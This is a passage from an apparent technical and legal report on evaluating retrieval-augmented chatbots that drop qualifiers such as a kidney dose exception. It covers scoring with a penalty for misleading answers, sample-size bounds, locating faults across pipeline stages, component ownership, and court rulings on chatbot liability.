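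The tool is useful for finding other failures. It flagged 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs, and even the best of 24 combinations of language and embedding models failed 16.9% of the time. All 24 used small or older models, and a small model did the grading, so current systems may do much better.

### Four outcomes

A team could sort the answers into four categories:

- **correct**: the right answer for the facts the user gave, such as 10 mg twice a day at 25 ml/min
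- **correct with condition**: the general answer with the qualifier that limits it
- **misled**: an answer that leaves out or reverses a qualifier that matters to the question
- **abstained**: no answer, or advice to ask someone else

Reporting only one of these rates can hide a trade-off. Suppose the pharmacy tries two pipelines on 200 questions whose answers depend on a qualifier:

| | Correct | Correct with condition | Misled | Abstained |
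|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 60 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Pipeline B | 40 | 60 | 10 | 90 |

A gives a useful answer to 80% of the questions and B to 50%, but A misleads 15% of users and B 5%. To choose between them, the pharmacy has to decide how bad a misleading answer is. If a useful answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a misleading answer loses k points, A scores 160 − 30k and B scores 100 − 10k. They tie at k = 3. For a question about an overdose, almost anyone would set k much higher and choose B, but A would be better for a question about opening hours.

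The penalty also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If its answer is right with probability p, the expected score is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p > k/(k + 1). With k = 4, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. With k = 19, the threshold is 95%.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used k = 4 to compare three commercial products on 1,000 factual questions, each asked three times. They had collected one document for each question and later found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They kept these as tests of whether a product admits that its documents have a gap. Any answer to a gap question counted as wrong, even if it was true:

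| Product | Correct | Abstained | Answered gap questions | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy partly because it almost never declined to answer. Of its 53 answers to gap questions, 33 were factually right, and ordinary accuracy counted them as correct even though they came from the model's memory. Answering from memory works for public facts, but the model has no memory of a company's internal rules.

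CustomGPT.ai employees wrote the paper, so they have an interest in a test that rewards declining to answer. Their product came last overall, and they released all the answers and judgements. Its lead over OpenAI on gap questions is too small to mean anything, about three questions out of 18 compared with four. The setups also differed, because only the OpenAI and Gemini products had an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, and Gemini ran one of Google's lighter models.

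The gap questions resemble the twin with M's kidney rule removed, because in both the document exists but lacks a fact. They don't cover the more dangerous case in which the retriever returns a dose without its exception. A product could decline all 18 gap questions and still recommend 20 mg to a patient with weak kidneys.

### Nuggets for the qualifiers

The four categories need a precise definition of a complete answer, and nuggets can provide it. Organisers of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, have used these small factual claims for more than two decades, according to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025). The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) divides them into "vital" nuggets, which a full answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which are helpful but not essential. Its main score is:

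strict vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports / all vital nuggets

For "How much M should I take?", the vital nuggets would include "the adult dose is 20 mg twice a day" and "the dose is halved below 30 ml/min". "Swallow the tablet with water" would be an okay nugget. If those two vital nuggets were the only ones, an answer that gave just the adult dose would score 1/2. Adding "ask your doctor if you have kidney problems" would not raise the score, because the strict score gives no credit for partial support.

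This is still an average, so it is safer to require an answer to include every vital qualifier that applies. Maiztegui and colleagues' tool, for example, scores an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of faithfulness, relevance, completeness, clarity and matching keywords, and passes it if the average is at least 0.5. An answer that scored 1 on faithfulness, relevance and clarity but 0 on completeness and keywords would average 0.6 and pass.

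A language model can draft the nuggets, but people should check them against the whole source document. TREC's assessors rewrite unclear nuggets, split complicated ones and change their importance. People are also needed because a competent system can guess what a model would put on the list, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out. In a pharmacy, a system could learn to add a routine kidney warning to every answer. The twin without the kidney rule helps catch this, because the warning would appear there too.

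Nuggets don't catch invented claims, so the team needs a faithfulness check as well.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a pipeline misleads nobody in 300 tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n tests:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

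| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that answers 1,000 such questions a day could pass all 300 tests and still mislead ten people a day. One failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit on the rate of misleading answers from 1% to about 1.6%.

Tests on the same document aren't independent, because a badly placed chunk boundary affects every question about the exception it cuts off. A standard correction for m questions per document is:

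effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results on the same document. With 300 questions, ten per leaflet, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is about 55, and a test with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of about 5%. One question on each of 300 leaflets would be much more informative.

Repeating a question can reveal that a pipeline answers it unreliably, but it doesn't test any more documents. *RAGOps* (2025) notes that both retrieval and generation involve randomness, since fast vector search is approximate and a model can word its answer differently each time. A pipeline that fails one run in ten on a given question passes a single run 90% of the time and three runs in a row 73% of the time. Do Rosario and colleagues had 54 results per product on the gap questions, but these came from only 18 questions,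 and each product's count changed by at most one between repeats.

Rare but severe cases need their own sample. If one user in 200 has a condition that makes the standard dose dangerous, a random sample of 300 user questions will include only one or two from such people. The team should draw its tests from the qualifiers it ranked as most harmful to miss and report that failure rate separately. If 5,000 leaflets contain 15,000 critical qualifiers, there could still be about 150 failures in total even if a test of 300 finds none. The pharmacy should therefore test every interaction that could kill someone.

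### Retesting after a change

A result applies only to the version of the system that the team tested. Badagi and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests whenever the code, model or prompt changes, and at regular intervals, because a provider can update a hosted model without telling its customers. A change to the index needs a retest too, since a new leaflet can push an old exception out of the top results.

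Even an apparent upgrade can make answers violate the expected relation. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small embedding model with a larger one from the same company, 0% to 13.6% of answers violated it, depending on the dataset. Splitting each chunk in two before indexing caused violations in 5% to 14.7% of cases.

Retests should include questions that leave out necessary information, such as "How much M should I take?" from a user who has weak kidneys and doesn't mention them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which such prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to do worse after a change of model or prompt.

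Testers should also compare individual cases before and after the change. If both versions fail 10 of 300 cases, the new version may still have fixed eight old failures and introduced eight new ones. If one of the new failures involves a fatal interaction, the new version is worse.

### Checking the evidence without a judge

Some of this testing doesn't need a language model. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe AuditKIT, a software library from their company, Lexsi Labs. Four of its seven automatic checks for retrieval pipelines are especially relevant to lost qualifiers:

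- whether the retriever found a complete set of the evidence needed
- whether that evidence was still in the final context
- whether the documents were current on the date of the decision
- whether the system abstained exactly when the question was unanswerable

For M, someone would record that a complete answer needs both the dose line and the kidney rule. If the retriever returned only the dose line, the completeness check would fail, even if the answer was perfectly faithful to the retrieved text. The date check would catch a superseded leaflet, provided the collection includes the dates when each version was valid.

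A small case study in the same paper shows why completeness matters. It compared two retrievers on six questions that each required two paragraphs to answer. Both retrievers found at least one of the paragraphs for five questions, but the recall scores imply that one retriever found both paragraphs for four questions and the other for only two.

Arora and colleagues did not try the seven new checks in this study, and automatic tests with edited documents are still only planned. The checks also require someone to list the necessary evidence, which is the same work as listing the qualifiers for a twin-document test.

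### Objections to the test

A clumsy edit to the twin could affect the answer in ways a real document wouldn't, but the most important result comes from the unedited original leaflet. If the pipeline recommends the full dose for a patient at 25 ml/min based on that leaflet, it has failed, whatever it answers with the twin. The twin helps teams interpret answers that look right. When a publisher has added or changed an exception, teams can also use successive versions of the real document as twins.

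**Duplicates** are a more serious problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that 32% of the facts in its clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. If the pharmacy's page for pharmacists repeats M's kidney rule, removing the rule from the leaflet may not change the answer. The team might then wrongly conclude that the model answered from memory.

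To avoid this, the team should search the whole collection for other copies before making the edit, and change those too. It should leave the copies in place when it tests the original, because users of the live system benefit from them.

The computing cost is modest. Do Rosario and colleagues spent less than $900 on about 16,000 answers and 33,000 judgements, or under six cents per answer. Testing 300 qualifiers with two questions, three versions of each leaflet and three repeats would take 5,400 answers, which would cost about $300 at that rate. If each qualifier is in a different leaflet, the pharmacy can edit all 300 leaflets at once and needs only three indexes. Most of the expense is human time. If a pharmacist spends 20 minutes writing and checking each case, 300 cases take 100 hours. A team with less time could start with the 60 most harmful qualifiers.

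**Judges** can miss the omissions that the test is meant to find. When people checked 100 of the comparisons by Kim and colleagues, they disagreed with the judge on eight. In seven of those, the judge rated two answers equivalent and the people didn't, typically because one answer left out a detail or was more precise. Asking about each vital qualifier separately works better than asking whether two answers match, as the fact-by-fact checks on clinical notes showed. For M, a program can also search the answer for "10 mg" and "30 ml/min" and send any answer without them to a person.

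Omissions that the judge misses also weaken the statistics. If the judge catches a share s of the misleading answers and flags none in n tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/(n × s). With 300 tests, that limit is 1% for a judge that catches every misleading answer, 1.1% for one that catches 90%, and 4% for one that catches 25%. The team can estimate s by deleting qualifiers from correct answers and measuring the share of these damaged answers that the judge flags.

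## Locating the fault among components and teams

Suppose that in a test, a patient with kidney function of 25 ml/min asks about M, and the pipeline gives a misleading recommendation of 20 mg twice a day. The pharmacy has to find out where the pipeline lost the kidney rule and who should repair the fault. A developer can trace the rule through the logs, or replace one stage's output with a perfect version and rerun the later stages.

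### Tracing the missing rule

Tracing requires a record of each step, including the leaflet version, the chunks with their scores and the exact prompt. The developer then searches for "30 ml/min" at each point:

| Where the developer looks | Likely cause if the rule is missing |
|---|---|
| The original leaflet | The author left it out or put it in another document |
| The text extracted from the file | The software that reads PDFs or web pages dropped it |
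| The chunk that contains the dose | A cut separated the two |
| The retriever's results | The rule's own chunk scored too low |
| The reranked results | The reranker moved it below the cutoff |
| The prompt | Truncation, duplicate removal or compression deleted it |
| The answer | The model left it out |

Tracing thousands of answers by hand would take too long. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, built a tool that locates faults from the logs alone, without a reference answer. In one of its checks, a small language model lists the information a question needs, then looks for each piece in the prompt, in the chunks the reranker excluded, and in the answer. If a piece appears only in the excluded chunks, that suggests the reranker is at fault. The tool takes about five seconds and costs about half a cent per question. It located faults with an F1 score of 0.73,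 compared with 0.58 for Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex, general coding agents given the same logs.

The researchers ran 300 questions through each of five open-source pipelines. Of the 1,500 answers, 357 were wrong, and in 252 of those runs at least one stage before the answering model was faulty. Another 202 runs had a faulty stage but still produced a correct answer, so a team that investigates only wrong answers will miss many faults. Language models with access to the reference answers labelled the faulty stages, so these counts depend on how accurate those labels are.

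The labelling rules, read literally, would assign no fault in M's case. Under these rules, the retriever is faulty only if none of its chunks contains information needed for the answer, and the dose line contains some. The model is faulty if it omits something the user explicitly asked for, but the user asked only for the dose.

Naveed and colleagues also deliberately damaged single stages of running pipelines. When they confirmed that the retriever had lost the evidence, the answer was wrong in 49 of 50 cases. When they damaged the search query, for example by cutting it in half or adding a wrong year, only 36 of 210 answers were wrong. Later stages can often compensate for a bad search query, but rarely for missing evidence. Only one of the query tests dropped a date or qualifier, so the low error rate is weak evidence about that kind of damage.

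### Sorting errors by stage

Leung and colleagues divide pipeline errors into 16 types: three in chunking, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. M's answer could fit several of them. Chunking may have separated the kidney rule from the medicine's name, an error they call context mismatch, and the retriever may then have missed the rule. When several stages go wrong, Leung and colleagues assign the error to the earliest, because early errors cause later ones. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but it would count M's case only as a chunking error, although better retrieval might also have corrected the answer.

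They used an automatic classifier to sort the errors of their own pipeline on 3,108 English questions. They then changed how it split text and passed more chunks to the model:

| Stage | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Only 34 of the original 832 errors were fabricated content, the type most people associate with language models. The researchers made the changes at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much each one helped.

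The classifier is not very reliable. It assigned the same stage as human annotators for 218 of 377 errors (57.8%), and it attributed errors to the answering model too often. Of the 161 errors that the annotators traced to retrieval, it assigned 40 to generation.

One possible reason is that the classifier attributes an error to the model whenever the share of the evidence the model received reaches a threshold. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a similar tool with a threshold of 70%, chosen because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence. Suppose a complete answer about M needs four passages and the retriever finds all but the one containing the kidney rule. That is 75% of the evidence, so the tool would attribute the error to the model instead of the retriever. The threshold has to be 100% to detect lost qualifiers.

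An older tool separates the retriever from the model more simply. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, combine claim recall, which is the same as context recall, with a second measure:

context utilisation = reference claims in both the context and the answer / reference claims in the context

If the reference answer about M has two claims, the dose and the kidney rule, the two measures distinguish the two failures:

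| What happened | Claim recall | Context utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever missed the rule | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| The model received the rule and left it out | 2/2 | 1/2 |

Like context recall, this depends on a reference answer that includes the rule. It also treats the retriever as a single unit, so a badly placed cut looks like a retrieval failure.

The tool also measures where incorrect claims come from. In eight systems from 2024, 26–37% of all claims in the answers were incorrect but supported by a retrieved chunk that also contained correct information. Only 3–10% were incorrect and had no support in any chunk. The tool counts a claim as incorrect if the reference answer doesn't support it, so some of these claims may have been true additions. Even so, far more of the doubtful claims came from relevant chunks than from invention. The models are too old for the exact figures to apply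 now.

### Replacing one stage and rerunning the rest

Tracing shows where the rule disappeared, but not whether restoring it would have corrected the answer. To test that, a developer can put the dose and the kidney rule in one chunk by hand, rebuild the index and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, the developer can place that chunk first in the results and, if that fails too, paste the rule into the prompt. If only the last change produces the correct 10 mg, something between the ranking and the prompt is removing the rule.

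Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used this method on a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model writes 500 possible captions from those words, and a reranker picks one. Paid workers corrected the output of one component for 1,000 images, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other workers rated the captions:

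| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, although the system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to improve. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, much less than months of work on the wrong component.

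Some corrections made the captions worse. When workers fixed only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers correctly removed "computer" from the list, but the language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. A repair to M's pipeline could also make answers worse. If the indexing team adds a long note to every chunk, the last chunk may no longer fit in the prompt.

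Replacement is less reliable with agents, because each search depends on the previous ones. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a known fault in one step of a search, let the agent continue, and tested whether several methods could identify the faulty step. When the fault was in the documents retrieved at the second or third step, no method identified the right step in more than 48% of the failures.

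Another experiment changed a single fact in a document at the second step and tested two methods of finding the faulty step. Both methods repaired one step at a time, starting with the first, and stopped as soon as a repair produced the right answer. The method that kept the later searches as they were found the faulty step in 59% of 51 failures, while the method that let the agent redo them found it in only 14%. When the agent redoes everything after the first step, it can fetch a clean copy of the document at the second, so the method wrongly picks the first step, which would explain the low score. Both methods also relied on having the correct answer to compare with, which a live service doesn't have.

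### When two repairs only work together

A developer who repairs one stage at a time can also miss faults that overlap. Suppose the pharmacy tests its pipeline with perfect chunking, perfect ranking, or both:

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Chunking | 62% |
| Ranking | 61% |
| Both | 85% |

Two repairs can each gain little alone but much more together if most failed questions need an exception that is both separated from the name of its medicine and ranked too low. Fixing only the separation leaves the exception too far down the list, and fixing only the ranking brings up a fragment that doesn't name the medicine. The score is 60 with neither repair, 62 or 61 with just one, and 85 with both, so 22 of the 25 points gained (85 − 62 − 61 + 60) appear only when the pharmacy makes both repairs.

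The credit for each repair depends on the order. Chunking adds 2 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, is the average over all possible orders:

- chunking: ½ × [(62 − 60) + (85 − 61)] = 13 points
- ranking: ½ × [(61 − 60) + (85 − 62)] = 12 points

The shares add up to the full 25 points and show that both stages matter about equally. They are mainly useful for preventing a bad decision, because two managers who assessed the repairs separately would see gains of 2 points and 1 point and might cancel both projects.

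The shares don't show that the chunking team made more mistakes. On 200 test questions, the difference between 13 and 12 points is two questions, which could easily be chance. The shares also depend on what counts as a perfect stage and which stages the pharmacy includes. With five stages, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations to test. The shares don't reflect what each team promised to do, so a search vendor could account for 12 points of the possible improvement and still have met every term of its contract.

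Overlap is sometimes weaker. In the captioning study, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting everything. A team therefore has to measure the gain from the combined repair to find out how much the separate gains overlap.

### Requirements between components

If the chunking, ranking and answering components all met their requirements, the pharmacy should ask whether those requirements were enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". Thomas (2016) gives the example of the Boeing 787 battery fires, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. When battery voltage was low, a power unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the crew could not redirect smoke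 out of the cabin.

M's retriever has to return relevant passages, and the model has to report them accurately. Neither requirement mentions exceptions. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, is a way to find such gaps. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, it starts from the harm and works backwards. For M, the steps could be:

1. Name the harm: a patient takes twice the right dose.
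2. Name the hazard that could lead to it: an answer gives a dose without a condition that may apply to the user.
3. Turn the hazard into a constraint: every answer about a dose must include those conditions, ask about them or decline to give a dose.
4. Decide which component or person enforces the constraint, and look for ways that could fail.

The constraint covers the whole pipeline, so the pharmacy has to divide it into requirements for each handover:

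| Requirement | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A document must identify the product, the patients and the period it covers | Document author | Review before publication |
| A passage must carry the conditions under which it is true, or a link to them | Indexing team | Look up known exceptions and count the rules stored without them |
| A search that returns a rule must also return its linked exceptions | Search team or vendor | Compare the results with the links |
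| The prompt must keep those exceptions, with their headings and dates | Application team | Compare the text before and after trimming |
| The answer must include every condition that the user's question leaves open | Deployer, with a pharmacist | Run the twin-document test |
| A supplier must announce changes to its model or search service | Deployer | Put it in the contract and retest after each change |

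The second and third requirements can be written as one rule. Let E(p) be the set of exceptions to passage p, and C the context:

if p is in C, then every member of E(p) is in C.

A program can check this on every question in milliseconds, without a language model. If the check fails for M's dose line, the software can fetch the missing exception before the model answers. Building E(p) is the difficult part. A language model could draft the links, but a pharmacist would have to check the dangerous ones, and some exceptions have their own exceptions. A missing link would also make the check pass when it should fail.

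The pharmacy should also record why each requirement exists. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter from Leveson's book, recommends tracing every design decision to the goal or constraint it serves. Without that record, an engineer trying to cut costs next year might remove the linked exceptions because they look unnecessary.

It is unclear how many errors this approach would prevent. In the data from Naveed and colleagues, only eight of the 357 wrong answers had no faulty stage, which suggests that ordinary component faults explain most errors on ordinary questions. But their labels would miss a lost exception like M's, so the eight cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's approach transfers to AI, where developers often specify behaviour through examples instead of procedures. It also warns that people may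 mistake passing a detailed analysis for being safe. STPA also takes a lot of expert time, so a pharmacy has a stronger case for using it than a film recommendation service does.

### Who should own the answer

Several people and companies could have prevented M's misleading answer, but each controls only part of the pipeline:

| Candidate | What they can repair | What they usually can't see or change |
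|---|---|---|
| Document author | Unclear headings, missing cross-references, old versions | How software cuts and ranks the text |
| Indexing team | Bad cuts, lost footnotes, missing links | Which exceptions are medically important |
| Embedding or search vendor | Poor handling of negation, missing filters | The customer's documents and users |
| Model developer | Conditions that the model omits | What the retriever failed to find |
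| Deployer | The choice of components, the tests, the decision to launch | The inside of purchased components |

Without a single owner for the final answer, nobody is responsible for the requirements between components. The owner needs the authority to fund the chunking and ranking repairs together and to stop the system from answering dose questions until the repairs work. Users and staff also need one place to report bad answers. The deployer is the natural choice because it selects the components and is the only candidate that can test them together on its own documents.

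The main objection is that an owner can be accountable for things it cannot repair. A pharmacy cannot retrain a vendor's embedding model, and may not even learn that the vendor has changed it. Other teams may also stop checking their own work once someone else is accountable for the result. And after an accident, a named owner is easy to blame. Thomas (2015) warns against "root cause seduction", the belief that an accident has one cause, because it leads organisations to fix symptoms and have the same accident again. The pharmacy might discipline the owner and add M's kidney rule to the prompt, and a month later an answer might omit the weight limit for teenagers. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson likewise argues that an accident investigation should go beyond blame and examine social and organisational causes.

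These are good arguments against an owner without power, but they don't solve the problems with shared ownership. The pharmacy could make one person responsible for the final answer, with control of the repair budget and the right to stop the service, and still name someone to check each requirement in the earlier table. The owner also needs access to the logs, as well as contracts that require vendors to announce changes. Without these, the owner could do little to fix wrong answers.

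### Should authors write self-contained paragraphs?

Authors could prevent many of these losses by writing paragraphs that make sense on their own. For example, M's dose line would name the medicine and include the kidney limit. Authors know the exceptions better than the indexing team. The improved text would also help every search system that uses it, and readers who land mid-page.

There is some evidence for this from the error taxonomy. The classifier found no chunking errors on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and Leung and colleagues attribute this to its self-contained paragraphs. But annotators had prepared those paragraphs to answer the test questions, which no leaflet author can do. The pipeline still got 25% of the CLAPnq questions wrong, compared with 27% on the other English set. The two sets are too different for a fair comparison, but self-contained paragraphs didn't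 prevent the other kinds of error.

Repeating exceptions also makes documents longer. If a leaflet has 12 dose statements and each needs four 20-token exceptions, the exceptions take up 960 tokens, about a third of a 3,000-token leaflet. The copies can also become inconsistent. If the manufacturer raises the kidney limit from 30 to 45 ml/min and an editor updates only 11 of the 12 statements, a retriever may return the outdated one. Often the deployer can't ask for changes, because the text is a law, a regulator has approved its wording, or another company wrote it.

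A better approach is to have authors mark which statements each exception limits, and have the indexing software copy the exception into every chunk that contains one of those statements. The leaflet stays readable, and authors have only one original of each exception to update. For documents from outside, the indexing team would have to add the marks itself, starting with the exceptions whose omission could lead to injury.

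## Who is legally responsible for the answer

What a pharmacy owes a patient who takes double the right dose of M depends on which law the patient relies on, even if the pharmacy has named an internal owner for its answers. Some laws apply only to false statements, while others also cover true statements that mislead. Some require negligence, and some compensate for an injury but not for lost money. The reply about M, "20 mg twice a day" with a correct link to the leaflet, fits some of these laws much better than others.

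### Air Canada and the linked page

In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a customer wrong information along with a link to the right information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case as a small claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but didn't get it.

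The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement
- this reliance caused a loss

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

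Most of this reasoning would help M's patient. A true dose given without its exception can count as "misleading", and the link to the leaflet would be a weak defence because it would leave patients to check the pharmacy's answer against the pharmacy's own document. The patient would still have to prove negligence, which could depend on the pharmacy's test records. If the pharmacy had tested its most dangerous exceptions against the leaflets, it could show that it took care, whereas high faithfulness scores would be much weaker evidence.

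The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing them. It also didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot used retrieval, or even a language model. Moffatt used it 19 days before ChatGPT was released, so it may well have followed a script.

### A chatbot whose sources were correct

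A German case from May 2026 involved a system closer to a retrieval pipeline. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, told a visitor that the company's two directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. The company said that its contractor had given the chatbot only a vector database made from the company's own web pages and common questions. None of those texts called the directors specialists.

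But the website had advertised that some of the company's current or former doctors were specialists. The chatbot may have applied this true statement to the directors, although the company said the cause was impossible to determine.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed the chatbot's answers to the company and granted the whole claim. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's account of the judgment, explains that the court asked whether the company was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the prompt and a keyword filter, which the court took as proof of control. The company also argued, unsuccessfully, that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

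DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with Moffatt's case. The ruling was not final in June 2026, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported that the company could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The court's test makes it hard for a deployer to blame the technology. If the pharmacy can add M's kidney rule to the prompt an hour after a complaint, it has influence over the answer. But being able to correct a known fault doesn't mean the pharmacy could have foreseen it. Foreseeability could matter a great deal when a patient claims damages for negligence, though it matters little when a court only orders a company to stop.

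A company that buys the system from someone else may still be liable for its answers. *Trust is not enough* discusses a German Supreme Court ruling on a retailer that sent product data to Google, which turned the data into advertisements. The retailer could be liable for those advertisements even if it didn't know about them, because it could have arranged to have influence over them. A pharmacy that sends its leaflets to a vendor and displays the resulting answers is in a similar position, although the ruling was about advertising law.

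### Google's own words

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), decided a case about Google's AI Overviews. When someone typed the name of a publishing house, Google suggested adding the word "scam". The Overview for that search began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious business practices, subscription traps and companies with which it had no connection. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company and didn't mention the publisher, so Google had applied a passage about one company to another.

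The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement, so Google couldn't rely on the rules that protect search engines when they only link to other people's pages. The Overview had its own wording and structure, and only Google could influence the system that wrote it. Above all, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made.

Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper front pages, since some people read only the headline. The Overview made sense by itself and didn't warn that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google responded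 to the ruling by repeating that "people can dig deeper and verify."

The court also found that Google could have checked the Overview by comparing it with its source web pages. A faithfulness test is similar but may compare the answer only with retrieved chunks, not whole pages. A deployer that relies on such a test could miss errors that a court would expect it to find.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants in a fast procedure with a lower standard of proof. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (12 June 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same result. Besides Munich and Hamm, Vetrugno cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's invented claim and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle. But a Berlin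 court reached a different result on AI Overviews four days after the Munich ruling.

### When every sentence has a source

M's answer makes only one claim, and that claim is in the linked leaflet. This is an important difference from the Munich case, and the Berlin case is closer in this respect. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI Overviews and similar AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its perfumes. The court held that Google had not adopted these texts as its own. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user recognises them as a new format for search results and knows that the AI is summarising other people's pages. The court also found that the published pages determined the content, whereas the Munich court had emphasised Google's control of the algorithms.

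SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin answers largely stayed within the search results, and that court was applying trademark law, where the test is whether a company used a brand name in its own commercial communication. On this reading, the further an answer goes beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own statement. The provider would then have more protection for the reply about M than for the Munich Overview, because the reply repeats the leaflet's dose exactly. That protection would be misplaced, since the patient can't tell that the next paragraph of the leaflet halves the dose.

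I would not expect a pharmacy to get this protection, though. The Berlin reasoning depends on what people expect from a search engine that covers the whole web and doesn't favour particular sources. A pharmacy chooses its own leaflets, sells the medicine and answers under its own name, so Moffatt and the Hamm ruling are better comparisons. Even in Munich, where some of the claims may have come from customer reviews, the court still attributed them to Google because Google had turned them into new statements.

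It is less clear whether the Munich approach covers what an answer leaves out. The court refused to ban one criticism that the Overview didn't contain but readers might infer from it. It explained that an implied claim can be unlawful only if it is factual and readers have no real choice but to infer it. If a user writes "I have weak kidneys" and the pharmacy replies "20 mg twice a day", the reply strongly implies that this dose is right for someone with weak kidneys. The implication is much weaker if the user never mentions kidneys.

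The Munich ruling would help M's patient establish whose statement the answer was, but the patient would still have to prove the rest of the claim. The publisher in the Munich case complained about damage to its own reputation, whereas the patient is only a reader of the answer. The publisher could also get an injunction without proving fault, but a patient who seeks damages for an injury under general German law normally has to show at least negligence.

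### True statements that mislead by omission

EU consumer law has a rule against the kind of omission in M's answer. Article 7 of the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies when a business leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision about a transaction, and the omission is likely to lead the consumer to a different decision. The rule can apply even if every statement the business made is true. Article 6 also covers factually correct information if its overall presentation is likely to deceive.

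The kidney rule is clearly material to someone deciding whether to buy M. Article 7 allows for media with little space or time, such as a short radio advertisement, but a chat reply has room to state the rule. The Directive also protects groups who are especially vulnerable to a product because of a physical infirmity, if the business could reasonably foresee that vulnerability. A court then considers how the practice affects an average member of that group. People with weak kidneys are a foreseeable group for M because the leaflet has a rule about them.

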